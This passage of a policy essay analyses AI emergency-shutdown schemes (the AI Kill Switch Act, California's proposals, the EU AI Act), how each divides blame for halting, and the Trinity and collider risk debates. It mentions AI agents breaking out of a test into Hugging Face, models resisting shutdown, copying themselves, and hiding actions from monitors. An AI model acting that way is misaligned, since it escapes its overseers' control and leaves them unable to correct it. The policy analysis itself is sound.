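Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu called the bill necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

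The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The revenue test leaves gaps. A new company could train a frontier model with investors' money and have no duties until the year after its sales reached $500 million. A company that published a model's weights and sold no online service would also have no duties. The bill does not name cloud providers. A provider that sells access to another company's model might count as operating it, but one that only rents out machines probably would not.

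A covered company must be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not explicitly mention stopping a model's training.

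Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An incident means that, outside structured testing, a system has done at least one of the following:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
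- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only one of these requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the department could act on a warning sign, such as a model hiding its actions from monitors, before a disaster. But the incident must already have happened, so a test suggesting that a model might help someone build a weapon would not be enough.

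For the same reason, the bill would probably not have authorised the order against Fable 5, since officials feared what attackers might do with the model rather than anything it had done. Lieu and Moran still cited the government's 12 June action when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

The exclusion of structured testing is more awkward, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill might not count as an incident under it, and that one of the models involved had not been released. The department could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the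 bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so a company would have a reasonable case in court that the breach was excluded. Congress could settle this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

#### The order and the appeal

If the homeland security secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the secretary "may" order the company to respond in proportion to it, up to a full shutdown. The secretary acts through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither has to agree.

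The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed, which the department must check. The preserved weights could help show that the halt was justified, but the public may not see this evidence because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stands in the meantime. The secretary must answer within five days, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so once the secretary has ordered a halt, doing nothing keeps it in place and omission bias favours caution.

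Breaking the bill's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. That larger fine is about 15 days' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. The richer company might be tempted to keep a popular model running while it fought the order. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which might worry it more than the fine.

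#### How the bill divides blame

The AI Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker, but it makes a halt more conspicuous than a failure to halt. If the secretary issues an order, Congress must receive a report explaining the decision and naming the company. The bill requires no explanation when the secretary receives an incident report and does nothing, so a secretary worried about blame could easily prefer not to act.

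Congress could fix much of this with one clause requiring a written decision, with reasons, after every incident report. The secretary would then be on record for deciding against a halt as well as for ordering one. The company's report would also help by proving what the secretary knew, as Jassy's warning did for Bessent in June, although 15 days is a long time to wait for it.

The bill neither shields nor compensates anyone for a mistaken halt. Good faith matters only as one factor in setting the size of a fine. A company that withdraws its own model before any order gets no protection from customers who sue over lost service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related worry that businesses could struggle to keep operating if a model they depend on is shut down.

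By early October the bill had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January. Broadband Breakfast quotes him calling it "a common sense idea". If the bill doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

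### California's second attempt

On 18 November 2026, California's Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and a power to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The recommendations came from a state agency advised by four outside experts. They have no legal force until the legislature acts, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

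The developer would have the first duty to contain a danger, and the state would step in if the developer failed or refused. UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They could therefore act before an incident, which the federal bill would not allow. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it.

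California's plan would also require developers to work with cloud providers on procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to models, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state concedes in its report that models already running on independent servers elsewhere are hard to disable. Companies would report serious incidents within 48 hours, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24.

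After every shutdown order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and publish what it had learned in updated guidance. An independent account of whether the order was justified could benefit both the developer and the officials who issued it. But officials who decide not to intervene need as much scrutiny, and their decisions would not trigger an investigation.

If the law has the developer act first, an executive may wait for the state to take responsibility for an unpopular decision, while the state waits for proof that the developer has refused. A deadline would help. For instance, the law could require the developer to contain the danger within six hours or tell officials in writing why it had not. The decision would then pass to a named official.

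Independent testers could supply the evidence for that decision. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommendations include having the state consider assigning auditors itself. An auditor the company could not replace would risk less by recommending a halt.

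### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has such a law. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce these provisions. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American bill's maximum penalty.

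Before asking for any such measure, the Commission may open a discussion with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This could produce a better solution than a sudden order, but it gives both sides a respectable reason to delay. The power to withdraw a model applies to models on the European market, so it might not cover an unreleased model being tested in California.

The Act creates a panel of independent scientists who can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert makes it harder for the Commission to claim ignorance later, but doesn't oblige it to act. The 27 commissioners usually take important decisions collectively, which spreads the blame both for ordering a halt and for failing to order one, so it is unclear whether this makes them more or less willing to act.

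The following table sets out who would probably take the blame under each scheme.

| Scheme | Who decides | Blame for a needless halt | Blame for a missed halt | Protection or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a cluster operator for its own machines | Whichever company stopped the model | Mainly the developer | None for halting |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | The secretary | The company, and the secretary if a report had arrived | None for halting |
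| California's recommendations | The developer first, then state officials | Whoever ordered the halt | The developer and the officials | A court could suspend a mistaken order |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission as a body | The provider and the Commission | The provider could sue, but would have to show a serious breach of EU law to win damages |

None of these schemes makes a single party responsible for a missed halt. By Naumov and Tao's theorem, doing so would mean taking away the developer's power to stop its own model. A more realistic aim is to ensure that the official who decides last expects at least as much blame for ignoring a danger as for halting a harmless model.

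### Naming a responsible manager

Britain tried to solve a similar problem in its banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, banks must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

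Regulators have used the regime against a manager responsible for technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly. He was in a similar position to an executive who lets a risky model launch go ahead. But the fine came five years later, and few other managers have been fined under the regime.

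An AI law could require each developer to name a manager who must halt a model when specified dangers appear. In the model of expected blame, this would increase the manager's share of the blame for a missed halt and so lower their threshold for halting. The manager would need the authority to stop a model without the chief executive's approval. Without it, the manager would be a scapegoat, like the powerless intermediaries whom people punished in Oexl's experiment.

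The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in Congress, would allow up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly break some of its provisions, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threat of prison would frighten an executive more than a fine like Abarca's, but it might also discourage competent people from taking the job or writing down their doubts. Britain's test of reasonable steps handles this better because it protects a manager who investigated properly and made a defensible decision that turned out badly.

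### Letting a rule order the halt

American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The exchanges first adopted these circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020 the market hit the 7% limit on four days. No official had to decide that investors were panicking, so no individual could be blamed for overreacting.

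A badly chosen trigger can itself cause problems. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market twice in its first week, and regulators suspended it. Critics argued that investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped.

Stock exchanges have a public price index, and a 15-minute pause does little harm, but AI companies have no agreed measure of danger. A developer near a threshold could choose easier tests, and withdrawing a public model because of one bad score could be very disruptive for its users. Automatic halts are more promising for events that computers can detect directly, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test. The company could program the run to stop at once and require a senior person's signature to restart it. If California's account of OpenAI's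 escape on 20 September is correct, such a rule would have saved most of two hours.

Some companies already sell tools that stop less than a whole model. One from Salesforce's MuleSoft can stop a single agent by blocking its credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can also stop one request or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. Many more false alarms are tolerable from a rule that stops one agent than from a rule that stops a whole model.

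Legislators can also decide what happens when officials do nothing. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would require the government to review powerful models before release but let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. An overworked or timid agency would then approve models by default. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead pause advanced development until a new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so inaction by officials would prolong the pause.

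Chips could enforce a similar default. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. If that authorisation expired every month, an official could stop a model by not renewing it. But one mistake or one successful attack on the licensing system could stop many useful systems at once.

### Protecting a halt made in good faith

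American internet law offers a precedent for protecting companies that act cautiously. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. An earlier court had found CompuServe, which did not review its users' posts, not liable. Companies that tried to remove harmful material therefore ran a greater legal risk than companies that left it alone. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, part of which protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

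A similar rule for AI could protect a developer or cloud provider from claims for lost service when it halted a model over a documented danger. It would lower the expected cost of halting without reducing the blame for failing to halt. Section 230 is a poor model for preserving that blame, because another part of it protects services that leave harmful posts up. An AI law that protected both choices equally might give companies no more reason to halt than they had before.

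Good-faith protection needs limits because many cloud providers compete with their customers, and a provider could cite safety while cutting off a rival's model. In a comparable dispute in 2019, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect a security company that blocked a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. An AI law could require the provider to record its evidence before the halt and give that record to an independent reviewer within days. Customers could still sue if the provider had invented the danger.

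Legal immunity would not compensate a business like Legion LegalTech for losing a model it depended on. Governments already pay farmers for healthy poultry destroyed to contain bird flu, partly to give them less reason to hide an outbreak. A similar fund for customers harmed by a mistaken AI halt could reduce anger at whoever ordered it. Compensating the developer is harder to justify if its carelessness created the danger.

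People who ask for a halt from inside a company also need protection. California's recommendations would extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Investigating causes rather than culprits might also encourage people to speak. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a federal board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. This could reveal more about what went wrong, but it would also make executives less afraid of failing to act.

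### Vague triggers and abuse of power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer about who decides, but its definition of losing control is very broad. Read literally, the definition could cover a system pursuing any unintended goal, and AI agents often do things their operators did not ask for. The department could update its definitions of companies and systems, but the bill does not instruct it to do the same for incidents.

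A more precise definition would help, though no list can anticipate every danger. Lawmakers could require a specific threat of serious harm for a full shutdown and allow milder orders on weaker evidence. The requirement that orders be proportionate already supports this approach. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the proposals for exposing companies to untested shutdown procedures. Rehearsals would help here, because a company that has practised switching to an older model can halt the new one with less damage and less blame.

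Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or help a favoured rival. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration before the Fable 5 order makes this fear realistic. The danger already exists without a new law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and court review would at least make abuse easier to challenge.

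That protection would be incomplete because the AI Kill Switch Act leaves export controls as they are. An official who could not prove an incident might use those controls again. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to shut down a public model inside the United States, except in genuine export cases.

An expiry date would also limit abuse. If an order lapsed after 14 days unless the secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, a company could not lose its product indefinitely because an official ignored its appeal. But the secretary would then have to take responsibility again to continue a halt, and could end it by doing nothing. A secretary who feared blame would have a reason to let the order lapse even if the model were still dangerous. If a small panel decided on renewals and published its votes, its members would share the blame for continuing a halt, and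 there would be a record of who wanted to end it.

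## Trinity and the Large Hadron Collider: risks that would leave nobody to punish

The fines, reports to Congress and court reviews in these shutdown laws only work if people survive the disaster. A fine of $20 million a day does not deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave no court to collect the money. In 1945, physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. From 1999, critics of two particle colliders feared they could destroy the Earth. In both cases, nobody could have punished the people in charge if the worst had happened.

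### Why penalties fail when nobody survives

Suppose a company would gain G from something dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is p, the chance that a court survives the catastrophe is s, and the penalty is F. A company that cares only about money will hold back if

p × s × F > G

Legislators can often make up for a small chance of punishment by raising F. If the authorities catch only one polluter in ten, they can fine that one ten times as much. But when s is zero, no penalty is large enough. Prison, electoral defeat and public disgrace also fail, because somebody has to impose them.

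The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener saw this difficulty as part of a wider problem. In the tragedy of the commons, many people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) described how societies misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes. People find it hard to imagine a disaster they have never seen, and huge numbers of deaths numb their feelings. Penalties also do too little to discourage those who create the risk, a problem Wiener called "underdeterrence". He thought the best reason for taking precautions was that nobody can learn from experience with such disasters.

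The American judge Richard Posner examined several of these dangers in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), including asteroids, abrupt climate change, engineered diseases and collider accidents. According to Wiener's 2005 review of the book, Posner set the threshold for catastrophe so high that even a pandemic that killed 20 to 40 million people did not count. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that the law was making "little contribution" to controlling such dangers, and that society could not leave the task to scientists. He wanted the government to review new scientific projects for catastrophic risk and to cancel or change some collider experiments. Both measures would apply before a disaster, while officials were still alive to enforce them.

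But officials also neglect disasters that would leave plenty of survivors. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) gives the example of New Orleans, which flooded in 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the chance of such a flood at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years. Officials could expect angry survivors and investigations, yet the city still flooded. So the lack of anyone left to punish them cannot fully explain why officials neglect rare dangers.

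### The calculation behind Trinity

On 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the fire spread around the world. Physicists also considered whether the oceans could burn in a similar way.

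Such a fire can spread only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates and found that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Their report dates from August 1946, but physicists on the project, including Hans Bethe, had reached the same conclusion well before the test in July 1945.

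The physicist Adrian Kent later reviewed this work in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He found the argument convincing because it relied on well-established physics. But he noted that Konopinski and his colleagues had admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They had also recommended further work, since their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

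A number appeared only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculation had come out slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. When he asked Bethe through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. He thought the conditions for ignition were so implausible that it made no sense to give any probability.

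Buck may have misunderstood Compton, but Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct her, and inferred that he had probably said what she reported. In the interview, Compton reportedly accepted a small risk, but his memoir, published three years earlier, describes a stricter standard, close to certainty. He recalled deciding in 1942 that nobody must ever build the bomb unless the physicists could firmly conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

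About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A leader could try to defend that in a war that had killed more than 20,000 people a day on average. But the comparison leaves out the generations who would never have been born, and nobody had asked the rest of the world whether it accepted the risk.

### Who could have stopped the test

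In July 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, could have refused to go ahead with the Trinity test. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, could have cancelled it, as could his superiors, the secretary of war and President Truman. Truman was in Germany to negotiate with Stalin and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Groves expected Congress to investigate him after the war if the project, which cost about $2 billion, produced nothing.

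The men in charge could therefore expect blame if they cancelled the test, but nobody would be left to blame them if it destroyed the world. If they had cared only about blame, they would have had no reason to investigate whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They had the calculation done anyway, and Compton, if his memoir is accurate, was ready to abandon the bomb over that risk.

Groves took more visible precautions against radioactive dust, a smaller danger than igniting the atmosphere. He delayed the test for about an hour and a half during storms, partly because rain could have washed the dust onto nearby towns, and he had soldiers ready to evacuate residents. This fits the no-survivor argument, since residents could have sued the Army over the dust but nobody would have been left to sue if the atmosphere had burned. A simpler explanation is that the physicists were sure the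 bomb would produce radioactive dust and almost sure it would not ignite the air.

On the eve of the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves was annoyed. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, later recalled that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

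### Strangelets, black holes and the safety reports

A collider speeds up particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the public dispute to a letter in *Scientific American* that July, in which a reader, Walter Wagner, raised the fear that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that the machine might produce strangelets.

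A strangelet is a hypothetical particle of "strange matter". If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually turn the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the possibility. Before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

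The fear of black holes then shifted to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. According to some theories, its collisions could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, but critics worried that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and grow.

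The main argument for safety came from cosmic rays. These particles from space have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a moon, they should have done so already. In 2003 a group of physicists working for CERN reviewed strangelets, black holes and other hypothetical dangers, and found no basis for any conceivable threat. For black holes, they relied on the expectation that any the collider produced would evaporate.

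Critics found a gap in the comparison with cosmic rays. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth, but one made by two beams colliding head-on might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. In 2008, a second group answered with evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Old stars of both kinds still exist, so any black holes the LHC could make must be harmless. The group concluded that there was "no conceivable danger".

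Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the study of dense stars on which the report relied. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN endorsed the report. The astronomical evidence doesn't depend on who collected it, but a worried member of the public had few ways to check the argument and mostly had to trust physicists, many of whom wanted to use the collider.

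### Kent's arithmetic of expected deaths

Kent objected to how physicists had decided that the risk from colliders was small enough, though he did not claim that the colliders were dangerous. Dar and colleagues, three theorists at CERN, had used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Brookhaven's own group had calculated several limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon, each with different assumptions about strangelets.

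Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the true risk equaled the limit.

| Who set the limit, and on what assumptions | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven's group, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
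| Brookhaven's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

He then asked whether the government would have allowed an experiment that was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and thought it clearly would not. Under standard risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, so he concluded that the limit of 2 in 100 million was not reassuring by itself. The leader of the CERN theorists called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

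These figures are upper limits on the risk, which Kent stressed could be zero. Brookhaven's group thought theory alone ruled out a disaster. Readers could easily mistake the limits for estimates. A 2005 Harvard Crimson review of Posner's book reported that Swiss and Israeli scientists had put "the danger at 1 in 500 million". That figure appears to be the limit Dar and colleagues found for a single year, presented as the risk itself.

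The physicists had also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 in a billion each year adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period. Brookhaven's group described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not ask the government to authorise the experiments again on the basis of the revised report. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

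Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect rejected a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. By the same proportion, the yearly risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 10^15. He estimated that counting future generations equally would make the loss about 10 million times greater, so the limit should fall to 1 in 10^22.

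Limits this strict might stop many useful activities, and Kent accepted that an experiment's benefits could sometimes justify a risk. He was less sympathetic to the suggestion that a collider is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid, which has roughly a 1 in a billion chance of doing so each year. People do not usually excuse a company for killing bystanders on the grounds that many more people die of natural causes.

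Kent recommended that society agree on limits for acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. Such a limit can restrain people even if a disaster would leave no survivors, because anyone can compare the risk assessment with it before the experiment begins. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton at least set his limit before he saw the result, though he chose the number himself.

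### Why the lawsuit against the LHC failed

In March 2008 Wagner and a fellow critic, Luis Sancho, representing themselves, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. CERN was hard to sue in a US court, so they relied on a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. They argued that the US government should have done such a study because it had helped pay for the collider.

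Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the American contribution to the collider was too small for the law to apply. Johnson praised her for taking the plaintiffs seriously. Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their objection through politics. Even if they had won, the law would only have required a pause while the government wrote its study.

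In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. Ordinarily, a person whose fears seem speculative can wait and claim damages if the harm occurs, but nobody would be alive to do so after a planet-ending accident.

European courts were no easier to use. CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland protect it from lawsuits in both countries, and a Swiss court dismissed a case for that reason. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. The treaties require CERN to offer some way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but Johnson doubted this would help critics, because CERN controls the procedure. He thought the LHC's computing work in Illinois might allow a court there to hear a case against CERN.

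So CERN's immunity, the wording of an environmental law and the rules on who may sue kept the courts from considering whether the collider was dangerous. Congress could rewrite the environmental law, but CERN's immunity rests on treaties, and the rule against suing over speculative harm comes from the US Constitution.

### How a court could weigh such a claim

Johnson imagined a judge who did have to decide. American courts can temporarily forbid an activity if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from the activity than the defendant would from the ban. A ban on the LHC would leave thousands of people idle and delay important discoveries, but the end of the world would be much worse. The ruling would therefore depend on whether the plaintiffs' questions were serious.

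A judge cannot check advanced particle physics, especially when the hearing may take place only ten days after the defendant learns of the case. Expert witnesses would not settle the matter, since each would have a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of dying. Courts usually trust a theory more if other scientists accept it, but here the judge would have to decide whether the scientific community had properly assessed the danger of its own project, so the community's agreement would prove little. Nor could anyone test the critics' theory safely, because a test that confirmed it would cause the disaster they predict.

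A 1946 federal appeals case gave the critics some support. It concerned a coal mine in Kentucky that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The lower court had refused to stop the mining because a fatal accident was improbable. The appeals court disagreed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that rule would forbid almost everything, including running the railway, because almost every activity carries some risk of death.

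Cost-benefit analysis avoids such absolute rules, but Johnson showed that it gives unstable answers here. If the loss of humanity has infinite value, then any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, outweighs every possible benefit. Posner had avoided infinity by valuing each life at $50,000. He counted 6 billion people alive and another 6 billion in the future, which came to $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster in each of ten years, his sum for RHIC was

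$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − $0.5 billion in risk = a loss of $0.1 billion

Posner admitted that he had "plucked" his figure for RHIC's yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson raised it from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. But Posner's value for a life was already deliberately low. Wiener points out in a review that US regulators were using about $7 million. At that value, the lives of everyone then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, and the same chance of disaster would have an expected cost of about $42 billion, more than any plausible benefit from RHIC. Johnson is right that small changes can reverse Posner's result, but such changes matter less if one values lives as regulators do.

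Johnson recommended that judges examine the people and institutions behind the science by asking whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientists had made mistakes or been too ready to believe the experiment was safe, and whether money or careers had influenced them. Judges routinely ask such questions about doctors and accountants. In the RHIC case, they would have found that the reviewers had made elementary errors about risk and that the CERN theorists who vouched for RHIC belonged to a laboratory planning similar collisions. Those findings would justify pausing the experiment until an independent group had reviewed it, though they would not show that RHIC was dangerous.

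### What made people careful

At Brookhaven, the pressure to be careful came from people who could cause trouble for the laboratory before the machine started. A magazine letter led to newspaper stories, and the director needed public support and government permission. Blame can therefore encourage caution before a catastrophe if outsiders know about the danger. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from knowing about the danger at Trinity, so the decision depended on the consciences and judgment of a few scientists and officials.

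Public pressure also gave the laboratories a reason to sound reassuring. The physicist Francesco Calogero reviewed the RHIC debate in 2000 and complained, as Johnson reports, that most colleagues he had spoken to cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. They had reason to worry about their projects, since Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993 because of its cost, after spending about $2 billion. Mangano said most governments funding CERN were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity" to close it.

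The worries led to reports but didn't delay either collider. Kent thought that more research and cautious preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. CERN did slow down after an accident in September 2008, when a faulty electrical connection tore part of the LHC from its concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN then restarted the machine at half its planned energy. Engineers could see the broken magnets, and everyone agreed about the cause.

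The LHC has since run at close to its full energy without destroying anything. That does not prove that the critics were foolish to ask for a better assessment, just as getting home unharmed does not prove that driving drunk was safe. Nor does it show what CERN would have done if its physicists had found a serious risk.

### Decision-makers would die too

An official who lets an AI system destroy humanity escapes blame but also dies. Most people care more about staying alive than about their reputation, so this is a powerful objection to the no-survivor argument.

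The model of expected blame can include it. Let D be the weight that officials give to their own death, in the same units as blame, and let r be the share of the risk that their halt would remove. Halting is then the better choice for the official when

p × [s × a × C + r × (1 − s) × D] > (1 − v) × h × H

Only the part about death includes r, because an official who halts a system may still die if a rival then causes the catastrophe. Survivors will blame the rival.

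The next table uses the earlier invented figures for AI, with many people sharing the blame for inaction (a = 0.2, C = 100, h = 0.9, H = 10, v = 0.5). D is 1,000, so officials fear their own death ten times as much as the full blame for a catastrophe.

| Situation | s | r | Halting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of catastrophes leave survivors, official ignores own death | 0.5 | – | 45% |
| Same, but official counts own death and a halt removes the whole risk | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9% |
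| Same, but a halt removes only 2% of the risk | 0.5 | 0.02 | 22.5% |
| No catastrophe leaves survivors, and a halt removes the whole risk | 0 | 1 | 0.45% |
| All catastrophes leave survivors | 1 | – | 22.5% |

When a halt removes the whole risk, officials are far more careful about a catastrophe that would kill them than about one they would live to answer for, so the lack of anyone to punish them hardly matters. When nearly all of the danger would move to rivals, fear of death adds much less to their caution, and the threshold for halting rises from 0.9% to 22.5%. Whether one halt changes the outcome therefore matters more than whether anyone would be left to assign blame.

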